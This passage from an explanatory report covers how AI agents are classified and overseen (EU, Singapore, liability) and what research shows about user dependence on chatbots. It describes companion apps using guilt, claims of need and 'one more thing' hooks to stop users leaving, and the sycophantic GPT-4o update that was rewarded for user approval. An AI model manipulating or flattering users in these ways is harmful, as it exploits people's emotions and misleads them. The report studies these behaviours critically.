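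The two frameworks treat the invoice agent differently. Suppose it can work out how to "keep our suppliers paid" without further instructions, which gives it capability 4. Reviewers would probably reject permission 4, since a wrong payment could be impossible to recover. They could accept permission 3 without a clerk approving each payment, because the one-day hold gives the company time to cancel mistakes. Without the hold, a clerk would have to approve each payment, or make the payments from a list the agent prepared (permission 2).

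TrustX puts the agent in Tier 3 because it carries out transactions through an outside bank. Removing the hold would make the agent more dangerous without changing its tier. The permission procedure is therefore more useful for choosing safeguards, while the tier helps a company with hundreds of agents decide which ones need outside validation.

The scores also depend on who assigns them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They give their example of a payment agent a 1 for action authority, although their definitions give full authority over transactions a 3. With a score of 1, the agent is in Tier 2, while their example of a system that only supports decisions is in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data.

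None of the twelve dimensions measures the user's dependence. A companion app with long-term memory would be in Tier 3 only because of its memory. Outside validators might confirm that the app keeps its data safe without examining whether people can stop using it.

### What Europe and Singapore require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

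Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. Software that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a manager makes every decision, while an agent that manages someone's calendar on its own probably is not.

These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

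Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still have overseers who approve almost everything. The trial of physicians in Pakistan suggests that training the overseers may not be enough. A company would have better evidence that its oversight works if it planted errors and counted how many its overseers caught.

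Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched guidance specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to take responsibility. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that, for the last part, organizations should tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for. Organizations should also consider training employees to oversee agents.

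A 20 May update to Singapore's framework for agentic AI added practices for automation bias, groups of agents and agents from other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, so it has no compliance deadline. But organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even agents they bought from someone else, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

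### Who should pay for the harm?

Liability gives companies another reason to provide good oversight. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, propose basing liability on an agent's level of autonomy, as British law does for self-driving vehicles. Under a 2018 act, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a 2024 act, the company legally responsible for the self-driving system, rather than the person in the driver's seat, is criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The person keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

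Soder and colleagues would generally hold users liable for AI agents with low autonomy and developers liable for those with high autonomy. Developers here include the companies that build the model and those that connect it to tools. These companies would often be jointly liable, so a victim would not have to work out whose part had failed. Soder and colleagues also suggest requiring logs of agents' decisions, and insurance that pays victims before responsibility is settled.

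In their summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at level 3 of the five-level scale, but in their main text, the user is still in charge at that level. Courts would need a firmer boundary between user and developer responsibility.

Linking liability to control makes sense because it puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm. But the autonomy level is only a rough measure of control. A customer who turned off every approval request would make the agent more autonomous and could shift liability to the developer by removing a safeguard. A developer could add approval requests mainly to keep users liable, even if few users would catch a dangerous action. Courts would also have to consider who chose the settings and whether the user had a realistic chance of noticing the problem.

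### Tracking changes instead of fixing a class

Any fixed class can go out of date. Engin and Hand (2025) point out in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that the same language model can summarize an article and then support a clinical decision. A system's role can also change gradually within one use. If doctors stop overriding a diagnostic program meant to advise them, the program is in effect making the decisions, even though it is still overseen only as an adviser.

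A company can deal with the first problem by classifying each use of a model separately, as ExxonMobil's procedure does. The second is harder because the software and its official purpose stay the same, so nothing obvious prompts a new review.

Engin and Hand propose tracking three continuous dimensions: who makes the decisions, how much the system does without intervention, and how people share responsibility for the results. An organization would set thresholds along these dimensions and change its oversight when a system crossed one. For example, it would switch to checking samples when there were too many outputs for people to check them all.

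They would keep fixed categories, such as the EU's risk tiers, as a baseline. They also warn that changing thresholds too often would confuse the people who have to follow them.

Engin and Hand acknowledge that measurement is the main difficulty. They suggest that a hospital could track how often doctors override a program. But if the rate fell from 15 per cent to 2 per cent, the doctors might have stopped checking or the program might have improved. Planting errors in the program's output could help show which had happened. Airports test their staff this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans.

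*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate how rigid the model's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Developers could then turn each trait up or down. Regulators could cap these traits for all agents and set stricter caps for sensitive uses, and insurers could charge more for riskier settings.

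Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the method on agents. Even if it worked, it could detect only changes in the model. A hospital would still have to test whether its doctors were checking the advice.

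## When does use become dependence, and which designs encourage it?

Dependence is difficult to identify because it can look like frequent use or attachment. A translator who keeps a chatbot open all day is a heavy user but might switch to a rival without regret. Someone who chats with an AI companion every evening and would miss it is attached, but may still see friends and get to bed on time. A manager who no longer dares to send an email until a chatbot has checked it is instrumentally dependent. A user who keeps cancelling plans with friends to talk to an AI companion, despite wanting to stop, is emotionally dependent.

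*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies psychology's four signs of attachment to AI: people try to stay close to someone, feel distress when separated, turn to them for comfort, and face the rest of life more confidently because of their support. Users of the companion app Replika said they felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, but less than that of a pet. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The evidence is weakest for the fourth sign, as De Freitas acknowledges. People show the same signs towards parents and spouses, so attachment to an AI is not harmful in itself and may do some good.

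Researchers can measure over-reliance on advice by counting the wrong answers that people accept, but this doesn't work for comfort, which isn't right or wrong. The amount of comfort someone seeks doesn't show whether they rely on it too much either. A hundred messages in the week after a funeral might be a sensible way to cope, while ten a day might replace the user's last friendship. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look for qualities such as compulsiveness and exclusivity.

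### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

To find these qualities in real conversations, Nguyen and colleagues drew up the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which consists of two lists. One has 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional over-reliance, such as users letting the AI decide whether their anger is justified, or telling it that nobody else can meet their needs. The other has 35 harms, which may affect the user, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers investigate whether reliance leads to harm instead of assuming that it does.

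A harm counts as relational only if the conversation links it to the AI. A user's misery about losing a job does not count just because the user mentions it to a chatbot. But when a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and it responded by asking his name, his distress at that reply counted.

Five annotators applied the lists to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2 per cent), and at least one harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5 per cent).

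Only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages contained any of the behaviours, and five conversations accounted for 61 per cent of those messages. The two most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which together made up 62 per cent of all instances. Nguyen and colleagues accept that neither is harmful in itself, so the 63.2 per cent should not be read as the share of users who relied on the AI too much. The behaviours closest to the definition of over-reliance were much rarer. Users claimed an exclusive bond with the AI 16 times, said that it reduced their need to talk to other people five times, and returned to it compulsively once.

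Compulsive use may be more common than that, because transcripts don't reliably show it. Someone who opens an app 40 times a day has little reason to mention it in a chat. Many of the histories were also too short to show how reliance develops. Of the 63 people whose records had usable dates and times, half had histories that spanned about two and a half hours or less.

The sample has other limits. All participants were English-speaking adults who had agreed to donate conversations, and people with the most troubling conversations may have refused. The researchers also left out 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories, because a character's jealousy is weak evidence of the user's feelings. The figures therefore cannot show how common over-reliance or harm is among companion users in general.

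They also cannot show that one causes the other. "Dependency" was the second most frequent harm, with 19 of 117 instances, but emotional dependence on the AI is also one of the 14 behaviours. Some of the overlap between reliance and harm therefore arises because both lists include dependence.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. At least one combination of model and instructions did this satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The two exceptions were compulsive return and reduced need for other people, which had hardly any examples. In the tests, one message in five contained the behaviour being tested, which is far more than in ordinary use. Claims of exclusivity, for instance, appeared only 16 times in 12,726 user messages. A detector that caught all 16 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other messages would raise about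 127 false alarms.

### Measuring dependence with questionnaires

A questionnaire can cover habits that a transcript misses. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 12 statements about the language model a person uses most, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six statements measure instrumental dependency, such as feeling uneasy about making decisions without the model. The other six measure relationship dependency, such as treating it as a genuine companion. Each half is scored from 6 to 36.

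The researchers gave 26 statements to 526 people in the UK. They dropped the statements that worked poorly, used half of the sample to see which of the remaining statements went together, and checked the result on the other half. Two groups of statements fitted the answers much better than one, but the groups shared about half of their variation, so people who relied on a model for decisions also tended to treat it as company. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model dependency scale* reports the same two groups among 402 German speakers.

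The scale also helps to separate dependence from frequent use. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), people who used a model several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency than people who used one less than daily, but no higher on relationship dependency. In the British sample, frequency was related to both. But frequency, location, device and input method (typing or speech) together explained only 16 per cent of the variation in instrumental scores and 19 per cent in relationship scores, so frequency of use is a poor substitute for asking people about their dependence.

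The meaning of a high score is less clear. The scoring instructions, reprinted in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), call for adding up the answers but set no threshold for dependence. Some statements on the scale describe benefits, such as feeling less alone. People who trusted their model and thought well of AI scored higher on both halves of the scale, so it may partly measure enthusiasm. Yankouskaya and colleagues say that dependency, as they use the term, does not necessarily mean anything is wrong. The term covers more than compulsive, exclusive or damaging reliance.

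Other scales may instead miss people who feel dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. 74 of them agreed that they were dependent on AI, but their overall scores were on the "disagree" side of the existing dependence scales in the survey, which did not include LLM-D12. Their typical answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4.

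Their own accounts help explain the mismatch. They described using chatbots out of habit and for almost everything, saving effort, and letting chatbots think for them. One had relied entirely on AI to pass a mathematics class. Another struggled to make decisions without consulting a chatbot first, and a programmer who now mostly reviewed AI-written code felt their coding skills fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship, but several of the scale items asked about emotional need, such as whether the person could bear to lose access.

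The survey also suggests that session length is a misleading sign of dependence. People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but the two groups did not clearly differ in session length. This makes sense for instrumental dependence, since someone who checks every small decision with a chatbot may need only 30 seconds for each.

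Milton and colleagues conclude that scales should start from people's own experience. Such scales would probably detect more instrumental dependence, but people may use the word "dependent" loosely. They can also misjudge whether a skill has faded. The students in Turkey, for example, did not notice how little they had learned. A better study would combine questionnaires with usage records and a test of what people can do without the AI.

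### Is "addiction" the right word?

Some researchers describe the worst cases as addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, has 11 questions adapted from the proposed criteria for gaming disorder, which include preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more and more) and loss of control.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, dispute applying the term "addiction" to AI use. They found no solid scientific evidence of a clinical addiction to tools like ChatGPT, according to a newspaper report, Bursa's *Study* (2025). Critics of the term say that too few studies show people suffering serious consequences or becoming unable to function. Symptom lists can also give odd results when applied to a useful tool. For example, an accountant who is irritable when the spreadsheet software fails, and uses it more each year, could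 seem to show both withdrawal and tolerance.

The word "addiction" may also change how people see themselves. The Greek newspaper To Vima describes an experiment with 824 adult Instagram users. When the researchers hinted that frequent use might be an addiction, most participants accepted the idea, even those with no real symptoms. Asking people in a survey whether they are addicted to AI could similarly inflate the number who say yes.

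Shen and co-authors (2026), who do use the term, agree that researchers should not treat everyday behaviour as an illness, but warn that real problems could go undiagnosed. Some evidence supports this worry. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that documented conflict, withdrawal, tolerance and relapse among users of AI companions, along with disrupted schoolwork and sleep. A teenager who loses sleep every night and has repeatedly failed to stop needs help, even if psychiatrists have not agreed on a name for the problem.

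"Addictive" can also describe a product instead of a patient. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari argue that people worry too much about AI subverting human control and too little about it seducing them. They think an AI that is both superior and submissive has a new kind of appeal, and they doubt that a lonely person with no alternative can meaningfully consent to the relationship. Their warning concerns what such products could do and does not depend on a diagnosis.

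The critics seem to be right about most users. Heavy use, fondness and even a fading skill are not clinical addiction, and calling them that would make the serious cases harder to identify. "Dependence" covers those cases without implying that researchers have established a new disorder. The addiction research is still useful for its emphasis on failed attempts to stop, which message counts and measures of affection do not capture.

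### Designs that encourage dependence

UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that chatbot design may contribute to dependence, because a system that grants almost any request, instantly and with little effort, is hard to stop using. Companion apps often add *relationship-seeking behaviour*, which is behaviour that invites attachment, such as simulated emotion, talk about the system's own life and signs of personal interest in the user.

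**Simulated affection** makes the user's relationship with an AI companion look mutual. Unlike a celebrity, who never answers most fans, a companion replies to everyone, appears to understand and rarely criticizes. It may also appear to need something in return. De Freitas argues that this makes leaving harder, because the user both gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to be suffering. In the conversations that Nguyen's team studied, one user felt guilty for not making more time for an AI partner.

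**Memory** makes the affection more convincing. A companion that asks how yesterday's job interview went seems to have been thinking about the user. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that remembered conversations build familiarity and trust. A user who switches to a rival app also loses that shared history. When Replika removed erotic role-play, many users wrote about the change as though they had lost someone. The shutdown of another companion app, Soulmate, left some users with grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

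**Constant availability** removes the breaks that occur in other relationships. A friend eventually has to sleep or go to work, so the conversation ends without anyone needing self-control. In interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked and others made it part of their bedtime routine. Constant availability is also valuable to someone in distress at night, when nobody else is awake.

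**Flattery** encourages people to return for approval. Of the 15 chatbot features Milton and colleagues asked about, only support for the user's thoughts and feelings clearly distinguished the people who called themselves dependent. They said it had somewhat increased their use, while the others reported little or no effect. Nearly all of them used general-purpose chatbots, so the problem is not limited to companion apps.

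These findings do not show that the features cause dependence. Lonely people may seek out affectionate systems, and people who are already dependent may value flattery more. Trials that randomly vary how much a system seeks a relationship with its users can distinguish between these explanations.

De Freitas would keep availability, empathy and validation, which can support a healthy attachment, and remove guilt appeals, simulated distress and abrupt changes to a companion's personality. This is a reasonable start, although validation is a doubtful thing to keep. A companion may help by telling a user their feelings are understandable, but it could do a lot of damage by agreeing with every suspicion the user has about their partner.

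### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Designs that make it harder to leave are easier to test, because many users say goodbye before closing the app and the software can detect this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones.

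They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai, 13.5 for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app. The average was about 31 per cent for all six apps and 37.4 per cent without Flourish.

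These conversations were short and the user was a machine, so the figures do not measure how often a long-standing user gets such replies. On some apps the researchers also picked popular characters at random, so a possessive reply might have come from a character that somebody had written to be possessive and that some users had chosen for that reason.

The researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to test whether the replies work. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one modelled on those in the audit. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments and the audit.

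| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Not applicable | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
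| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used several tactics.

Every tactic in the experiment kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was a hint from Jessie that there was one more thing to say before the user left. People then stayed for 98 seconds on average instead of 16. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages across all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. One person kept reassuring Jessie after saying goodbye.

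The effect is large in relative terms, but it amounts to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. Some of those messages only asked what the "one more thing" was. Participants were also told to say goodbye, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who had to leave. The experiment shows that a reply can delay one departure, but not that repeated delays make people dependent.

It also gives little support to the idea that simulated distress keeps users from leaving by making them feel responsible. Claiming to need the user had the smallest effect on messages, and guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic. But these people had talked with Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts a stronger effect on users who are already attached. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but neither is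 long enough to test the prediction.

Companions that beg or grab make people want to quit, as the last column of the table shows, so companies have a commercial reason to remove those tactics. The hint will probably stay in use, because it kept people longest without making them any more likely to leave the app for good. De Freitas and colleagues point out that such subtle tactics may therefore escape scrutiny.

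### How training for approval produced flattery

A chatbot can produce a manipulative line that nobody wrote. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the farewells came from developers' instructions, fine-tuning or the way the models were optimized. Training can produce behaviour that a company says it does not want, as happened with flattery at OpenAI in April 2025.

In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a language model's responses for several things at once, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. Training then favours the responses with the highest total. A much simplified version with two reward signals would be

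total reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × user approval,

where *w* is the weight on approval. Suppose a user plans to leave a job in anger. An honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With a weight of 0.1, the honest reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The developer has not asked for flattery at any point. Raising the weight above one third is enough to reverse the result in this invented example.

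Something similar seems to have happened in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

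OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included neither a test for flattery nor the company's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' unease and released the model.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company later called the release "the wrong call" and said it would treat such behaviour as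 a reason to block a launch.

A thumbs-up records whether a user liked one answer, but dependence develops over weeks or months. A user might approve of every reply in a conversation that leaves them more isolated. Memory could make this worse by letting the model build on earlier flattery. OpenAI saw memory worsen the problem in some cases but had no evidence that it increases flattery in general.

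This account comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that flattery can arise by accident and that ordinary tests can miss it. It provides no evidence that users became dependent, but dependence would have been hard to detect in the few days before OpenAI withdrew the update.

### Designed and accidental dependence

Dependence is *designed* if a company adds a feature because it makes the product harder to leave. It is *accidental* if it results from training, users' choices or simply the usefulness of the service, without anyone intending it.

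A business that earns more when people stay longer can blur the difference. Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and extra purchases. Suppose a company tests several farewells on its users and automatically keeps whichever produces the longest sessions. Based on the figures from the Jessie experiment, it would keep the hint about one more thing, and a check on whether users planned to quit would not reveal a problem. No employee would have decided to manipulate anyone, but the effect is no longer an accident once the company, which chose to reward time spent, has seen the result and kept it.

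Flourish, the app with no manipulative farewells, is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. Its record suggests that companion apps can work without such farewells. But the comparison included only one app with this business model, so Flourish's focus on wellness or its choice of language model may explain the result better.

The cause of the dependence affects what a company can do about it. The company can delete a guilt appeal that an employee wrote, but if training produced flattery, it has to change the rewards and test the model in long conversations, since each reply may look harmless by itself. Much instrumental dependence involves no manipulative feature, as with the student who wanted quick answers to pass mathematics and got them from AI.

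In such cases, Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding a little friction when a pattern recurs. If a user keeps deferring to a chatbot, it could ask what they think before giving advice, or offer several options instead of one verdict. It could encourage a user who treats it as their only support to consider turning to other people. They advise against stronger measures based on automatic detection alone, because interrupting a relationship that helps someone could do harm.

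To recognize a pattern, software must also monitor intimate conversations over weeks or months. A company could use the same records to work out which users are most attached and what keeps them talking. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want companies to collect as little of this information as possible, tell users about the monitoring and give them control over it.

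## What do trials and usage records show about dependence?

The best evidence on whether a chatbot's affectionate manner causes attachment comes from trials that randomly assign people to talk to a warm or a cold chatbot.

### A trial with five strengths of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,534 adults in the UK. The researchers set the same language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to five strengths of relationship-seeking behaviour. At the higher strengths, for example, its replies included jokes and claims of lived experience.

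A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. The researchers took about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one formal, and used them to train a further list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes formal ones more likely. In each conversation,

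new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector,

where λ is the strength. The five settings were −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1 (warmest).

The researchers steered the model rather than simply instructing it to be warm, because a user can undo an instruction by asking for a different manner. In tests of such requests, instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study of 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the steering strength, λ, and the replies stayed coherent. However, across a slightly wider range of strengths, the model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 per cent, so some of the effects of warmth may be effects of flattery.

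In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, and to use a model with or without summaries of their earlier conversations. They rated the model after every conversation and their attachment to it every week, and answered questions about their mental health and social lives before and after the four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and, about a month later, answered questions. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within them.

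The table gives the difference between the two warm settings and the two cold ones over the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 |
| The model was likeable | +5.4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
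| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal matters | +2.5 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Because chance decided who got which setting, these differences are good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* an experience, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same difference between liking and wanting. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting by sadness at the end of the week's conversations.

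In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points in a month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session, so about half of the change came from people getting used to the cold models.

Sadness at the end of the week rose by about two points a week across all settings, and slightly faster at the warmer ones. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this change was also faster at the warmer settings. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may partly be a reaction to the ending rather than a steadily growing need.

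The researchers also sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45.2 per cent and both fell for 18.1 per cent. Liking rose while wanting fell for 13.8 per cent. For the remaining 23.0 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the paper calls decoupled dependency. To express the effect of warmth on this pattern, the paper uses a measure from epidemiology:

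number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it).

There was one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed their emotions with a warm model, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, not its size, so someone whose sadness went from 10 to 12 while their liking went from 80 to 79 would count. The published figures also imply that about 21 per cent of people who used a cold model fitted the pattern. The trial shows that warmth makes an early warning sign somewhat more common, but not that anyone used the model compulsively. It could hardly have shown that, because participants had a fixed schedule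 and received £12 an hour.

At the end of one test, participants could leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. But people also often said goodbye to the coldest model, so there was no clear overall difference between warm and cold models.

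### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a strength of about 0.5. The warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human.

The strength with the greatest effect matters because ordinary models are approaching it. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost a point a year, and the median 2025 model behaved like Llama at a strength of 0.28. This suggests that companies were moving towards the peak, though not necessarily on purpose. The estimate depends on an AI judge and on single replies, and newer models may not follow the same trend.

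In the survey before the trial, 33 per cent of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8 per cent weekly and 4 per cent daily. Only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship, while 68 per cent, presumably of those who had sought such support, had used a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT. A regulator who looked only at companion apps would therefore miss most of this use.

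The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. People who talked about their emotions scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who talked about politics, about three times the effect of warmth. Memory mostly made no difference, which is surprising if AI companions seem to care because they remember past conversations. Warmth may be enough to create that impression. People whose model had no memory still rated it 13 points more personalized if it was warm.

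### Effects on well-being

Warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average benefits or harms over four weeks.

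Participants who discussed their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed politics were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference reflects a missed benefit more than direct harm. This interpretation depends on the comparison between the two trials, which is the weaker one. A model trained for therapy might also do better than a general one.

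### ChatGPT, Replika and word games

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.3 minutes.

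Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent socializing. Neither change is good evidence about ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. A holiday or a change of season could have had the same effect.

In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused these outcomes. A bad month, for example, might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

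At the same amount of daily use, people with a voice version were less emotionally dependent than people with text, although this advantage faded among heavy users. Matching people by time weakens the comparison because it compares different sorts of people, which random assignment is supposed to prevent. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4, so someone who spent six minutes a day was a typical voice user but an unusually heavy text user.

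*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is a trial with preregistered hypotheses and a control group that did not use a chatbot. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, the groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, social health or the effect people thought the activity had on their relationships. The Replika group had reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

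People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had affected their social lives, mostly for the better. Their scores on a separate scale of social health did not show this effect. They may have been describing how much they enjoyed Replika, or a change too small for the scale to detect.

Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people who replied in each group, 40 (62 per cent) had kept playing the word games and 14 (22 per cent) had kept using Replika. By this measure, the games were more habit-forming than Replika, although a habit is not the same as dependence.

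### Why the results differ

| Trial | What it compared | Daily use | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and colder versions of one model | 5 to 10 minutes on weekdays | 4 weeks | Warmth increased attachment but not well-being |
| Fang and colleagues | Text and voice, and different topics | 5.3 minutes on average | 4 weeks | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |
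| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | At least 10 minutes | 3 weeks | No overall social effect |

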